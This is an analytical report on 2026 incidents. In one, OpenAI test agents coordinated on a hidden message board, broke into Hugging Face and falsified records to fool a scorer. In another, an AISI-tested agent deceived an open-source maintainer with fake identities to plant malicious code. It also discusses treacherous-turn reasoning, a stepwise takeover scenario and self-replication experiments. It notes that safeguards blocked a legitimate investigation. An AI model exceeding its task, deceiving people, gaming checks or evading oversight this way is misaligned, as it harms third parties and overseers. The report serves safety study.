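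Many volunteers sacrificed less than it seems, because they had already seen the calculated flag and assumed that the scorer would fail them for it. One recruiter made this argument to a reluctant agent, telling it that it had nothing to lose and that the result would help hundreds of others. An agent with a very large budget left was harder to persuade, but eventually concluded, "Sacrifice rational." Others protected their own scores. The agent that first proposed one kind of risky experiment canceled its own attempt minutes before finishing, because it judged the risk to its score too great.

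Even so, the investigators didn't notice agents trying to benefit from the group's work without contributing, which is a common problem in human groups.

The agents' training may explain much of this cooperation. About 95 percent of the attackers ran on a single research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents through an official tool. During training, some agents also used improvised channels, and sometimes earned rewards for doing so, which made the behavior more likely. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing prohibited data, rose sharply.

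Instances of a model without this training might cooperate much less. But the training had an ordinary commercial purpose, because agents that can divide up a job finish it faster. OpenAI also trains its other leading models to work together, so this research model may not stay unusual for long.

### The agents that objected

Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack went beyond their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. This rarely changed what they did. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

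Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused to take part because it recognized the activity as malicious. Another found that it could restart or delete Hugging Face's machines and decided not to, but kept using stolen credentials. A third had found a way to send email from the hijacked environment at Modal and wanted to ask a researcher for access to a private dataset, but first asked the board for consent. Another agent vetoed the email, saying it would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and the third agent obeyed.

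The agent that cast the veto used the same name as the one that had found the 14 sets of credentials and first got data out of Hugging Face's servers. Each name on the board usually belonged to a single agent, so this was probably the same one. If so, it was willing to break into a company but not to send one of the company's users a misleading email. This suggests the model had learned to avoid particular kinds of misconduct without learning to stay within the limits of its task.

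No agent is known to have alerted a person. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered it. Some decided that reporting the problem wasn't their job, and others saw no easy way to do it and didn't look for one. One agent that found an exposed private key called for urgent action, but it sent the message to the board.

The attackers' silence is unsurprising over so short a time. Even at the highest leak rate that David Robert Grimes estimated for human conspiracies, a group of 700 people would have only about a 0.2 percent chance of a leak in five days. The newcomers' behavior is more worrying, because nearly all the agents that came across the board during the attack joined in. They were in much the same position as members of the public who stumble on a plot, and tips from the public or informants foiled many of the American terrorist plots that Strom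 and colleagues studied. Nobody has tested whether more agents would have spoken up if they had had an easy way to reach a person.

### What the group did well and badly

In *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, Willison (2026) calls the attack "very sophisticated". The agents found previously unknown flaws and combined them with stolen credentials. They also improved their organization as they went. Within five days they had personal mailboxes, rules for reserving shared equipment, a system of vetoes, and digital signatures to prove who had sent a message.

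Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, however long it ran. For example, an agent stops running when it submits its work, so it can't watch the scorer. Several agents left behind programs that reported to the board after the agents had stopped, and one of these programs revealed part of the command that started the scorer. An agent working alone could have left the same program, but no other agent would have been there to read the result.

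But much of the group's effort went to waste. The successor complained of "too many duplicate efforts". Two agents invented mailboxes separately, and nobody wrote to the first one. One agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and took their silence as approval. Another told everyone to leave its work alone, then found that someone had overwritten it. After one agent impersonated another by mistake, the agents introduced signatures, but at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. The investigators could decode only 4,489 of the 5,855 files they identified on the board, and many of the others had arrived damaged or incomplete.

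Some experiments also seem to have shut down the agents that ran them. On the evening of July 9, one agent told the others to stop a certain test because the agents that had volunteered for it had all stopped responding. Seven agents had stopped running in the previous five minutes, more than in any other five-minute period for hours before or after. The investigators couldn't confirm that the test was the cause.

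The most damaging error was the false belief about the scorer, which hundreds of agents shared. The belief was reasonable, because the test's instructions also claimed that an agent would fail if it used any other method. It is still a good example of correlated failure, because most of the agents were instances of the same model and had read the same paper, and newcomers then read the conclusion on the board as an established fact. The founder told its successor that the scorer was strict, and the successor organized hundreds of agents around that claim.

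The group corrected other mistakes quickly. When an agent predicted that many systems would soon restart and they didn't, others pointed out the error. The mistake about the scorer was harder to check because an agent could learn its score only by ending its run. Aum's members also failed to test their assumptions, partly because contradicting Asahara was dangerous. The agents could disagree freely and still missed the mistake about the scorer, so open discussion is not much protection when everyone starts from the same wrong premise and can't easily check it.

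By July 13 the agents had broken into a well-defended company, which is what a human attacker would care about, but they had not achieved their own goal of finding a general way to fool the scorer. Wijk and colleagues warn that the AI agents they used for the analysis may have made the coordination look more impressive than it was. OpenAI still expects human attackers to copy and refine the method.

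### Why it took so long to connect the events

The agents did little to hide from people. Some described malicious files as harmless, and many tried to get past automated security checks, but the investigators found only rare and weak signs that agents were reasoning about how to avoid human attention. At least 96 of the transcripts contain records that agents had falsified in small tests to fool the scorer. Otherwise, the agents wrote out their plans openly on OpenAI's own systems.

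OpenAI's staff saw parts of this long before the attack:

| Date | What the companies noticed and did |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A security alert leads OpenAI's staff to ExploitGym agents using a message board, but they decide not to stop the test |
| July 5 | After the crash, OpenAI finds that someone has taken control of Artifactory, rebuilds it and resumes testing on July 7 |
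| July 13 | Hugging Face, which has detected the attack, cuts off the agents |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack publicly |
| July 17 | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack affected its data |
| July 19 | An alert leads OpenAI to agents breaking into its own systems |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack on Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |

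Hugging Face detected the attack within about two days of the first break-in, while OpenAI took nine days to learn that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI admits that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It says the leaders of incident detection and response didn't grasp in early July how much the messages between agents mattered.

OpenAI discovered the connection partly by chance. While investigating the alert of July 19, it found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored elsewhere. It contacted Hugging Face to have them revoked, then learned that Hugging Face had already done so, as Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Hugging Face had replaced two of the credentials after the attack.

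Hugging Face couldn't easily have made the connection from its side. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that AI agents had carried out the attack, but the company didn't know which model they ran on or who was behind them. The company suggested that someone had bypassed a commercial model's safeguards or was using a downloaded model. It had tried to analyze the attack with commercial AI models, but their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the work, so it used a downloadable model, GLM-5.2, instead.

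A human group that left this much evidence on its employer's computers would be taking a great risk. The agents went undetected for days because nobody was reading what they wrote. OpenAI has since expanded its automated monitoring of agents' reasoning, and estimates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, though it made this estimate after it knew what to look for. Such monitoring also works best on agents that write down what they are doing, as these did. An AI system trying to deceive people might reveal less in writing.

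OpenAI's commercial safeguards might have prevented the attack. In preliminary experiments after the incident, agents' tendency to break into systems outside their task fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the instructions and software that customers get. But developers often turn safeguards off during testing to find out what a new model can do, so the most capable models may run with the weakest safeguards before anyone knows how they will behave.

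## The UK live-internet tests, and whether a misaligned AI would wait

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, also turns off developers' safeguards in its cybersecurity tests. About two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, agents in one of these tests began targeting real people and organizations. AISI had deliberately given them access to the internet, so, unlike OpenAI's agents, they didn't have to break out of a sandbox.

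AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models were told to break into a cyber range, a simulated computer network built for such tests. In 10 of the runs, between July 25 and July 28, 2026, agents took actions on the live internet that AISI hadn't authorized. AISI counted 19 of these actions and found no evidence that they caused real harm. A second testing organization disclosed similar incidents on the day AISI published these results, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

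| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorized actions | Unauthorized actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The table makes Mythos 5 look much more likely to misbehave than GPT-5.6 Sol, but The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) points out that AISI may not have tested them under the same conditions. The runs also influenced one another. One Mythos 5 agent deliberately published the access code for an account on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and left other agents instructions for using it. Agents in three other runs, including the GPT-5.6 Sol run, found and used the access code.

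### An agent that pressured a maintainer

Most of the 19 actions came from a single Mythos 5 agent. While searching the internet for anything connected with the cyber range, it found an unrelated open-source project whose name matched a keyword. The agent wrongly concluded that a machine inside the range would install software from one of the developers it had found, so it tried to hide malicious code in that software.

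The agent offered the project's maintainer a real bug fix that contained the malicious code. When a member of the public warned that the code was dangerous, the agent denied it and edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It then used a second account to pose as a user who had checked the code and found nothing wrong. It also wrote to the maintainers under invented names. The maintainer refused the code.

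"Jia Tan" had probably used fake identities in the same way against the maintainer of XZ Utils, but Tan also did useful work for the project for over a year before adding the backdoor. AISI's agent had no such record. According to The Hacker News, GitHub held back automated checks on the agent's code because it was a first-time contributor. An attacker willing to spend a few months making honest contributions could have got past that precaution.

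The episode lasted about 34.5 hours, according to a timeline from AISI's technical report that Willison (2026) reproduces. The XZ Utils campaign lasted about 600 times as long. The agent was persistent, replacing its malicious code when people caught it and using three versions in all. The closest it came to patience was planning to post its fake endorsement a few minutes after its own denial, so that the two would look unconnected.

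It's unclear whether the agent knew it was dealing with real people. According to The Hacker News, it ruled out a different attack because it might cause real harm, but concluded shortly before submitting the malicious code that GitHub was probably real. AISI saw only summaries of the agent's reasoning, which may not be faithful. In a separate test, another Mythos 5 agent first judged that publishing malicious software in a public library would be wrong, then talked itself into believing it was in a simulation.

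AISI thinks the agent did all this to complete its task, and found that deception emerged without prompting. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made agents believe that no permitted solution existed. That mistake can't fully explain the rule-breaking, because agents also broke the rules when they had the instructions they needed. AISI hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone, because it had assumed the models' training made this unnecessary.

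AISI stopped every run within an hour of its security alert, so the tests don't show how long the agents would have continued. They also couldn't have revealed a plan lasting years, because an agent whose run will end within days has nothing to gain by waiting longer.

### What a time horizon measures

Nobody has observed an AI agent over several years, so people often use a measure called the time horizon to judge how far ahead agents could plan. METR, the nonprofit that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, gives agents a set of software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. It also pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that METR predicts the model will complete half the time.

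METR finds this length by fitting a curve to each model's results. If t is the time a task takes a person and H is the model's 50 percent time horizon, the curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β)

where β sets how quickly the model's chances fall as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the chance is one half. If β is 1 and H is 16 hours, the model has an 80 percent chance at tasks of 4 hours and a 99 percent chance only at tasks of about 10 minutes. (These values of β and H are just an illustration.) METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* doesn't report time horizons at 99 percent, because measuring them would take many more tasks.

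Recent measurements are very uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so the limit of its abilities was hard to determine. METR (2026) also fixed an error in its statistical model that cut recent results by up to 20 percent. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

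METR's November 20, 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information, models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks models can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand and lack error margins, which matter a lot here.

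The models did much worse at judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Estimates based on ordinary work inside AI companies are lower too. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from OpenAI and Google to estimate that OpenAI's models succeed 80 percent of the time only on tasks of up to about 16 minutes, and Google's on tasks of up to about 9 minutes. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's adjustment for unclear or unsolvable requests. On METR's tasks, Claude Mythos Preview was equally reliable on tasks of up to 4 hours. The gap is smaller at lower reliability. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly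 half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that by October OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of those tasks without human help, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent.

### Finishing a long task and hiding an aim

Even a reliable time horizon of a month wouldn't show that a model could keep a secret for a month. The measure describes how hard a task is, and METR says agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. A thousand separate one-hour problems also still count as one-hour tasks, however long they take in total.

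In METR's tests, the agent also gets a clear goal and has no reason to hide it. An AI with a secret aim would have to do its ordinary work well enough to avoid suspicion while people monitored, questioned and perhaps retrained it. A 50 percent success rate is useful to a programmer, who can run the agent again, but it would be far too low for keeping a secret. Even an AI with a 99.9 percent chance of getting through each day without giving itself away would have about a 31 percent chance of slipping at least once in a year.

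The AI would also have to decide when to strike. It couldn't practice this decision or check its answer beforehand, so it would rely on the kind of judgment METR found models to be weak at.

On the other hand, waiting may take less skill than a long project. A model's aims are in its weights, so each new instance would start with them even if it remembered nothing of earlier conversations. It could follow the simple rule of behaving well unless it sees a good enough opportunity. It would have to recognize the opportunity within a single run, but it wouldn't need to carry out a plan lasting years. So a model might be able to wait even if its time horizon is short. A long time horizon also might not make it good at hiding.

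### The case for waiting

The best-known argument that a misaligned AI would wait comes from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Suppose an AI wants something its developers would reject. While it is weak, it behaves well, because the developers would change it or switch it off if it revealed what it wanted. Its good behavior persuades people to trust it and give it more control. Once it is strong enough that nobody can stop it, it pursues its original goal. Bostrom calls this a "treacherous turn".

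If this is right, good behavior in tests is weak evidence that a model is safe, because a patient model with bad aims would pass as well as a model with good aims. Developers would fix or discard the impatient models that tests caught, so the misaligned models that remained would be mostly patient. More intelligent models might pass more tests only because they better understood what the testers wanted to see.

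The agents that attacked Hugging Face and the agents in AISI's test broke rules while people could still easily stop them, which is evidence against the idea that every misaligned AI will hide until it can win. But Bostrom's argument is about an AI whose aims extend beyond its current job. These agents were trying to pass a test, and they had no known reason to care what happened after it ended. A model that was waiting would have looked like the models in AISI's other 112 runs. Those runs give no reason to suspect that any model was waiting, but they don't rule it out.

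### The case for acting early

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that a model may not have time to wait. If it knows that its developer will replace it within months, it may have to act as soon as it has any chance of winning.

Developers replace models quickly. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and had released Astra 6.2 by late November, according to thezvi's newsletter *AI #196*. A company may keep offering an old model for a while or store its weights, but stored weights can't do anything unless someone runs them.

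A model also doesn't become more intelligent by waiting, because its weights stay the same unless someone trains it further. Its developer may use newer models to look for misbehavior. The older model might gain trust and access to more systems, but it could fall further behind the models used to monitor it.

An AI might act early because it misjudges its chances of seizing power, just as AISI's agent was wrong about who its target was and how attacking that target would help. It might also act early because its goal is much smaller than control of the world, so it sees no need to wait until it could defeat everyone.

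Ord's argument is weaker if the AI has something to lose. An AI that gets part of what it wants by cooperating might prefer that to an attack with a 1 percent chance of success. Its choice would also depend on how quickly that chance was growing.

### When waiting pays

This calculation is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose that an AI cares only about whether its attack eventually succeeds. Let p₀ be the chance of success if it attacks now, p₁ the chance if it attacks in a month, and h the chance that people catch or replace it during that month. If it waits, it has to get through the month before it can attack, so its overall chance is (1 − h)p₁. Waiting is better when

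p₁ / p₀ > 1 / (1 − h)

| Monthly chance of being caught or replaced (h) | Average time before this happens | Monthly growth in the chance of success needed to justify waiting | Chance needed after a year, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 months | 2% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 20 months | 5% | 1.9% |
| 15% | 7 months | 18% | 7% |
| 30% | 3 months | 43% | 72% |

The growth in the third column is relative, so an increase of 18 percent means going from a 1 percent chance to a 1.18 percent chance, not to 19 percent. At h = 15 percent, an AI that already has a 20 percent chance of success should never plan to wait a full year, because even certain success at the end of the year wouldn't make up for the risk of not reaching it.

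By the same numbers, the patience of the XZ Utils attacker would be unusual for an AI in this position. The AI would have about a 56 percent chance of lasting the 29 months of that campaign if its monthly risk were 2 percent, and less than a 1 percent chance if the risk were 15 percent.

The formula assumes that the AI can't predict when its developer will replace it. If the AI knew the date and thought it was unlikely to be caught earlier, it could wait to act until just before it was replaced. A developer that announces a retirement date months ahead might therefore see nothing wrong until the last few days.

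**Successors that share the aim.** The calculation changes if a replaced model expects the next one to want the same thing. Split the monthly risk into a chance c that people discover the aim and remove it for good, and a chance r that they simply replace the model. If s is the chance that the replacement shares the aim, the risk that matters is

h = c + r(1 − s)

With c at 2 percent and r at 13 percent, h is 15 percent if successors never share the aim, and waiting requires growth of 18 percent a month. If they share it half the time, h is 8.5 percent and the growth needed is about 9 percent. If they always share it, h and the growth needed both fall to 2 percent.

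Progress in AI would then help a waiting AI as well. A time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows by about 21 percent a month. A model's chance of seizing power needn't grow at the same rate, but a model with like-minded successors could expect them to be more capable than it is. It would also have more to lose from a failed attack, because developers investigating it might remove the shared aim from every later model. Bostrom suggested in 2014 that an AI might accept shutdown if it expected its developers to build another with similar goals.

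So Ord's argument is strongest when a model's successors don't share its aims, and Bostrom's is strongest when they do. Nobody knows how often a harmful aim would carry over from one model to the next. Models from one company may inherit the same flaw because the company trains them in similar ways, but even small changes in training could produce a different aim. A model would also find it hard to predict the aims of a successor that doesn't exist yet.

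### Could later agents play a longer game?

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack, thinks that agents could create this continuity themselves. Writing in a personal capacity in August 2026, she argued that a group of agents might soon be able to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company and keep it running. She describes how this could lead to a takeover:

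1. The hidden agents interfere with the systems meant to detect them.
2. The company develops more capable models, and the agents try to bring these over to their side.
3. The newer models hide and expand the operation while the company hands more of its work to AI.
4. The agents come to control the company and the development of later models.
5. Governments and armed forces depend on those models by then, which could let the agents seize power.

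The agents would be patient as a group even if no single model lasted long. They would raise s, the chance that a successor shares their aim, by winning over the newer models, and lower c by interfering with detection. Cotra accepts that the agents in July weren't trying very hard to hide or to plan for the long term, but thinks they could have done more of both if they had been trying to fool people instead of an automated scorer. She also worries that later groups may hide well enough that people don't get such a clear warning again.

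The July incidents offer some support for her second step, because agents in both cases used access or information that earlier agents had left behind. But the later agents were already working on similar tasks, so nobody had to persuade them to adopt a new aim. Persuading a model that was doing legitimate work and might report the attempt could be much harder.

Cotra expects agents to be capable of the first step toward a takeover, a hidden operation, within about six months, or by roughly the end of February 2027. She gives no such deadline for the takeover itself. One reader misread the forecast and objected that most ways of taking over the world, such as a robot uprising, won't be available within six months.

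Another reader suggested a simpler explanation of the July attack, that the agents were trying very hard to finish their tasks and found that secret messages and deception helped. That fits what investigators found in both incidents, and it weakens the case for a long-term plan, because an agent that wants only to finish its task has no reason to keep a hidden operation going afterwards. However, some of OpenAI's agents gave up their own chance of passing to help others, so their aims weren't always limited to their own runs.

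Cotra's forecast also assumes that agents will rapidly become more capable. Naam's figures suggest that agents are still unreliable at everyday work inside AI companies, where a hidden operation would have to survive. But OpenAI was slow to act on its agents' forbidden message boards, so how long a hidden operation lasts may depend as much on how closely a company watches its agents as on how well the agents plan.

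## Estimates of how many copies a rogue AI could run

An operation hidden inside an AI company could have a very large staff, because the company's machines can run many copies of one model at once. Holden Karnofsky estimated how many in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trains one already has the hardware to run a great many copies.

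Karnofsky imagined a system that could do almost any intellectual work a person can do from a computer, arriving around 2036. He based his figures on a report by Ajeya Cotra that estimates AI's computing needs partly by comparison with the human brain. Training the system would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, and running one copy would take about 10^14 operations a second. The training budget could therefore pay for

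10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 317 million years

of one copy's work. That is roughly 300 million copies working for a year each, which Karnofsky puts at 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population and over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces.

How many copies could work at the same moment depends on how long the training took. If the hardware did C operations of training in a time T, and one copy needs r operations a second, the same hardware can run

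N = C / (rT)

copies at once. Training that lasted a year gives 317 million, and training that lasted three months gives about 1.3 billion. The result is very sensitive to r. Karnofsky's running cost is a tenth of the central estimate in Cotra's report, and using the central estimate for that number alone would cut the count tenfold. He says that using all of the report's central assumptions would raise it.

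One reader objected that a company might spend its whole budget on training and have no money left to run copies. Karnofsky replied that once a model had proved so valuable, someone would probably provide the same amount again.

### What today's hardware can run

*How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (2025), by the research organization Epoch AI, makes a similar estimate for an existing company. It estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, for running its models. From this and the number of ChatGPT messages, it concludes that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the fragments of words that language models read and write).

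Epoch AI then converts tokens into human labor in two ways. The first assumes that a person thinks at 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which would make GPT-5's output equal to that of about 80 million people. The second draws on METR's software tests, in which GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. At that rate, the same output equals the work of 2.4 to 24 million people. Combining the two methods, Epoch AI estimates about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

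Karnofsky's method gives a figure inside that range. OpenAI's chips could do about 10^25 operations a day, enough to run about 1.2 million copies at 10^14 operations a second each. However, Karnofsky counted systems that could do nearly any remote job, while Epoch counted only work on tasks that GPT-5 could already do, so its 7 million digital workers could not replace 7 million employees.

The supply of AI hardware has grown quickly since then. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* finds that the world's capacity to run models more than triples each year. According to an October 2026 estimate listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the memory chips shipped through 2027 could support 33 to 171 million agents running frontier models at once, or billions using efficient open models. So the world is approaching the numbers that Karnofsky expected a single developer to have in 2036.

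A count of copies also means little without their speed. *Counting AGIs* (2024) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as expecting that by about 2027 the resources used to train a model will be able to run millions of instances of it, each 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed on 6 percent of its computing power. If halving the speed doubled the number of copies, the same chips could run 50 million copies at human speed. An attacker in a hurry would prefer the million fast copies, because they would finish a long chain of steps sooner.

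### Staying on the developer's machines

A misaligned AI wouldn't need to copy itself to become numerous, because its developer runs many copies of it anyway. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents for the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, and those agents didn't have to pay for hardware or steal it.

But most of a developer's capacity is used for customers' requests and research, and a hidden operation could use only what it diverted without anyone noticing. If it diverted 1 percent of the capacity in Epoch's 2025 estimate, it would have about 70,000 digital workers instead of 7 million, which is still more workers than almost any criminal group has.

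The developer can also switch the machines off, which can shut down a huge population of agents within days, although even the machines' owner may overlook some of them. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack on July 20, 2026, and by July 23 its staff had reported shutting down all work with that family of research models. They later found another version of the model still running and shut it down on July 29.

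OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI computing power in 2025, according to Epoch AI. An AI that copied its weights out of its developer's servers could try to rent or steal some of the rest.

### Renting machines

METR's 2024 analysis, *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, treated agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat, according to a summary in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). Such an agent would need an income, from honest work or crime, and would have to persuade a cloud company to accept it as a customer. Karnofsky suggests that it could impersonate a customer or pay a person to rent the servers.

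Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, estimate that a machine suitable for running a small model rents for $1 to $2 an hour. At $2, an AI earning $100 million a year could keep about 5,700 of these machines running all the time.

Whether a population of this kind grows depends on whether the copies on each machine earn more than its rent. Suppose the copies on one machine earn e dollars an hour, the machine costs c dollars an hour, and the AI spends everything it earns on the next month's rent. The number of machines is then multiplied by e/c every month. If the copies earn $3 an hour and rent is $2, ten machines become about 1,300 in a year, but if they earn $1.80, ten machines shrink to about three. Growth would slow as the copies used up the best-paid work and competed with one another and with other AI agents for hire.

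Renting on the scale of a large developer would cost between $10.5 billion and $16.8 billion a year, based on Epoch's estimate of 480,000 H100 equivalents and Air and colleagues' price of $5 to $8 an hour for two H100s. An AI spending that much would be one of the most conspicuous customers in the industry. The most capable models may also need specialized equipment, so an escaped frontier model might get fewer copies for its money than a small one.

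### Stealing machines

Stolen machines cost nothing, but the AI has to break into them. Air and colleagues told agents to break into a prepared server and set up a working copy of a model there. The table leaves out runs in which the agent refused.

| Model | Release | Runs | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 37 | 16% |
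| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 36 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (downloadable) | | 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (downloadable) | | 48 | 33% |

The Qwen models copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they copied a Qwen model instead, and their success rates measure skill at the task rather than an ability to escape. GPT-5.4 produced a working copy in only 15 percent of its 82 runs, partly because it refused in 46 of them.

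In a separate demonstration, Air and colleagues gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction, and it spread through a chain of three more machines in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each copy broke into the next machine without human help. But the researchers had made this easy by giving the agents the address of each target and using targets with one simple weakness, no defensive software and chips powerful enough to run the model. They think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would probably be finding machines that are both vulnerable and powerful enough.

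UK AISI found similar progress on separate parts of the problem, such as buying computing power and passing a bank's identity checks. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the best model's success rate on 11 simplified tasks rose from under 5 percent in early 2023 to over 60 percent by summer 2025. Models were better at obtaining money and computing power than at keeping their access to a machine. AISI thought the models were unlikely to succeed under real conditions, and cautioned that a model able to do every part might still fail at the whole task.

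A stolen population grows if each copy makes more than one new copy, on average, before someone removes it. That would take each copy slightly more than three tries at suitable machines with a 33 percent success rate, or about 17 with a 6 percent rate. In the experiment each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, while the median company takes ten days to detect an intrusion, according to figures that Air and colleagues cite. So defenders might not react in time, but nobody has measured how many suitable machines a copy could find.

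Anthropic has studied whether small models could avoid this shortage by spreading through cheap household devices. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* (2026) reports that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters (the numbers in a model's weights) could do many of the steps needed to spread but struggled to complete the whole sequence. GLM-5.2, the downloadable model that Hugging Face used to investigate the July attack, and stronger models completed the sequence in tests where some of the security had been removed. Anthropic projected that small models could complete it by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate, but expected them to spread slowly.

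Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, didn't think that getting a small model to work on cheap televisions amounted to a security crisis, and saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in Anthropic's post. Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) reports his comments and quotes Jessica Ji of Georgetown University, who said the chance of AI spreading this way was neither zero nor certain. Household devices are numerous, but a model small enough to run on them is much less capable than a frontier model, so the number of copies would be a poor measure of what they could do together.

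In all of these tests, people told the agents to copy themselves, so none measured whether a model would try to do so unprompted. AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts in its tests by late 2025, according to Air and colleagues.

### Why a thousand instances are not a thousand experts

More instances help only with work that they can divide. Some steps have to wait for earlier ones, and some take a fixed time, such as growing cells or waiting for a supplier to answer. If a share s of the work has to happen in sequence, N instances finish it faster than one instance by a factor of

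1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. When 5 percent of the work is sequential, 1,000 instances finish it only about 20 times as fast as one. At 1 percent, they finish it about 91 times as fast, and even a million instances could never do better than 100 times. Phil Trammell makes a related point about research in a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, arguing that progress by millions of automated researchers may depend on how well anyone can divide, coordinate and recombine their work.

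Coordination also uses computing power. If each of 1,000 instances writes one 200-token message an hour and reads all the others' messages, each has to read about 200,000 tokens an hour. That is within the range that GPT-5 used to do an hour's worth of human work. With 10,000 instances, each would have to read about 2 million tokens an hour. A large group therefore needs managers, summaries or separate teams, and these can pass on mistakes or leave out something important. The agents that attacked Hugging Face organized themselves in these ways and still duplicated a good deal of work.

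Instances of one model also tend to fail at the same things. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026), a study of how AI agents recover from failures, includes 144 pairs of repeat runs under matched conditions. Both runs succeeded in 85 pairs, both failed in 49, and 10 pairs had one success and one failure. When one run failed, the other also failed about 90 percent of the time. Each run failed a little over a third of the time, so if failures had been independent, both runs would have failed in about 20 pairs.

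The figures show that running an agent again may add very little. Someone with different training and experience would probably have a better chance of avoiding the mistake made in the first attempt. The figures don't prove that copies of a model are more alike than people are, because some of the tasks were probably harder than others, and two people might also both fail at a hard task.

### What 100 attempts are worth

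If an attacker makes 100 independent attempts, each with a 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. If all 100 share the same flaw and always succeed or fail together, the chance is still 1 percent.

Real attempts would usually fall between these extremes. In one case in the table, the copies form ten groups of ten, perhaps because each group uses a different plan, and each group succeeds or fails as a whole.

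| How the 100 attempts are related | Chance of at least one success | Chance of at least five successes |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 63% | 0.3% |
| Ten groups of ten that succeed or fail together | 10% | 10% |
| All succeed or fail together | 1% | 1% |

Every row has an average of one success, but the rows differ in whether successes come separately or all at once. If a single success is enough for a catastrophe, as with the most extreme pathogen that Bostrom imagines, the attacker does best with independent attempts. If the attacker needs several successes, as with bombs that each destroy one city, some correlation between attempts makes the attack more dangerous.

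An AI could make its copies less alike by giving them different information, tools and plans. It could also retrain some of them, but this might change their aims. None of this would help if the copies shared a mistake about the situation as a whole, like the Hugging Face agents' false belief about the scorer. Copies can also share a weakness, so once defenders have worked out how to recognize or block one copy, the same method may work against all the others.

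### People can run the same agents

The main objection to treating numbers as an advantage for rogue AI is that human attackers can rent or steal AI instances too. OpenAI warns organizations to stop assuming that individual human attackers' limited attention and ability to coordinate will constrain an attack. It expects attackers to deliberately use groups of AI agents, and calls this a credible near-term threat to companies.

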